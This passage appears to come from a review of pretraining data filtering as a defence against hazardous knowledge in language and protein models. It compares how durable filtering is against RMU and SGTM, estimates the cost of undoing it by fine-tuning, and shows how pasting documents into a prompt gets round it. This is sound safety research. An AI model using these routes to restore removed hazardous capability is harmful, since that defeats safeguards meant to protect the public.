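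| Kind of filtering | Fine-tuning text needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 1.5× |
| Not training on the prediction of medical tokens | 3× |
| Replacing medical tokens with blanks | 13× |

Document filtering was barely more durable than RMU here, whereas the weak document filter on Wikipedia lasted 6.5 times as long as RMU. Model size can't easily explain this difference, because Rathi and Radford found that filtering's advantage increases with size. Possible causes include different RMU settings and the medical text that their document filter leaves scattered through otherwise harmless pages.

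The gap between the two kinds of token filtering may have a similar cause. When the medical tokens stay visible as context, the model can learn how they relate to the harmless words that follow, which it can't do when blanks replace them. A filter therefore seems harder to undo when it leaves the model less of the subject to learn from, which is a reason to care about recall beyond its effect on the loss right after training.

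O'Brien and colleagues found that their 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Filtering was more than ten times as durable as the safeguards they added to finished models. The 300 million tokens are a large amount compared with other published fine-tuning tests, but only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens used in training.

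### The cost of undoing a filter

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single fine-tuning run like those of O'Brien and colleagues costs about $50 in rented computing, assuming that the person already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. Protection that is "ten times as durable" can therefore still be cheap to undo.

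Their own experiments used protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids in a protein much as a text model predicts words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters and removed viral proteins from the training data. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of those proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and this effect was larger in larger models. It hardly changed their performance on other proteins.

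Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every size. This cost about $15 for the 650-million-parameter model and between $47 and $79 for the 3-billion-parameter model, where it took well under 1% of the computation used in pretraining. The cost rises with size because larger models lose more performance to filtering, which outweighs their faster learning. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

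Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining text to recover, and they note that Rathi and Radford found the opposite. The two results may be compatible, because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more. If the text needed for recovery grows with model size, but more slowly than the model does, its share would rise in Maiwald and colleagues' setup and fall in Rathi and Radford's.

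The protein study's labels were probably much better than any classifier's labels for web pages, because a public database records which proteins come from viruses. Fine-tuning still restored the performance. Missed examples can make relearning quicker, but catching them all doesn't prevent it, since the person fine-tuning the model supplies the missing data. SGTM has the same limit, because at best it produces a model that has never learned the subject, and fine-tuning can still teach the subject to that model.

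The dollar figures may not apply directly to hazardous text, because Maiwald and colleagues trained one model per setting, used a single type of model, and measured prediction of viral proteins rather than any ability to cause harm. They also left out the cost of finding and preparing the data. That cost is small for protein sequences, most of which are public, but it could be large for a subject whose key documents are scarce or restricted.

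Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that removing information from a model does not by itself guarantee that relearning will be slow (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*).

Relearning matters most when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can then fine-tune the model. A developer who keeps the parameters private can refuse fine-tuning on hazardous text. For that developer, the model's hazardous knowledge before fine-tuning is the more relevant measure, and even the part of SGTM's removal that fine-tuning would easily reverse has some value.

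### Supplying the information in the prompt

Someone can also get around either method without changing the model. Filtering and SGTM limit the knowledge stored in the parameters, but the model can still read and answer questions about a hazardous paper that a user pastes in or a search tool retrieves.

O'Brien and colleagues confirmed this for their filtered models. Adding circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text, gave some protection, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt.

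Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness but didn't test for it. Their expectation is plausible, because ablation is meant to leave general reading ability intact. They recommend using SGTM as one of several layers of protection.

A supplied document probably helps a model more if the model has kept more background knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out a narrow subject, and their models retained plenty of ordinary biology to help interpret a paper. Rathi and Radford removed nearly all of medicine, and even when their token-filtered models produced medical terms, they usually misused them. Such a model might benefit less from a medical paper, although Rathi and Radford didn't test this. Removing the background as well would make a supplied document harder to use, but it would also remove harmless science that a developer usually wants to keep.
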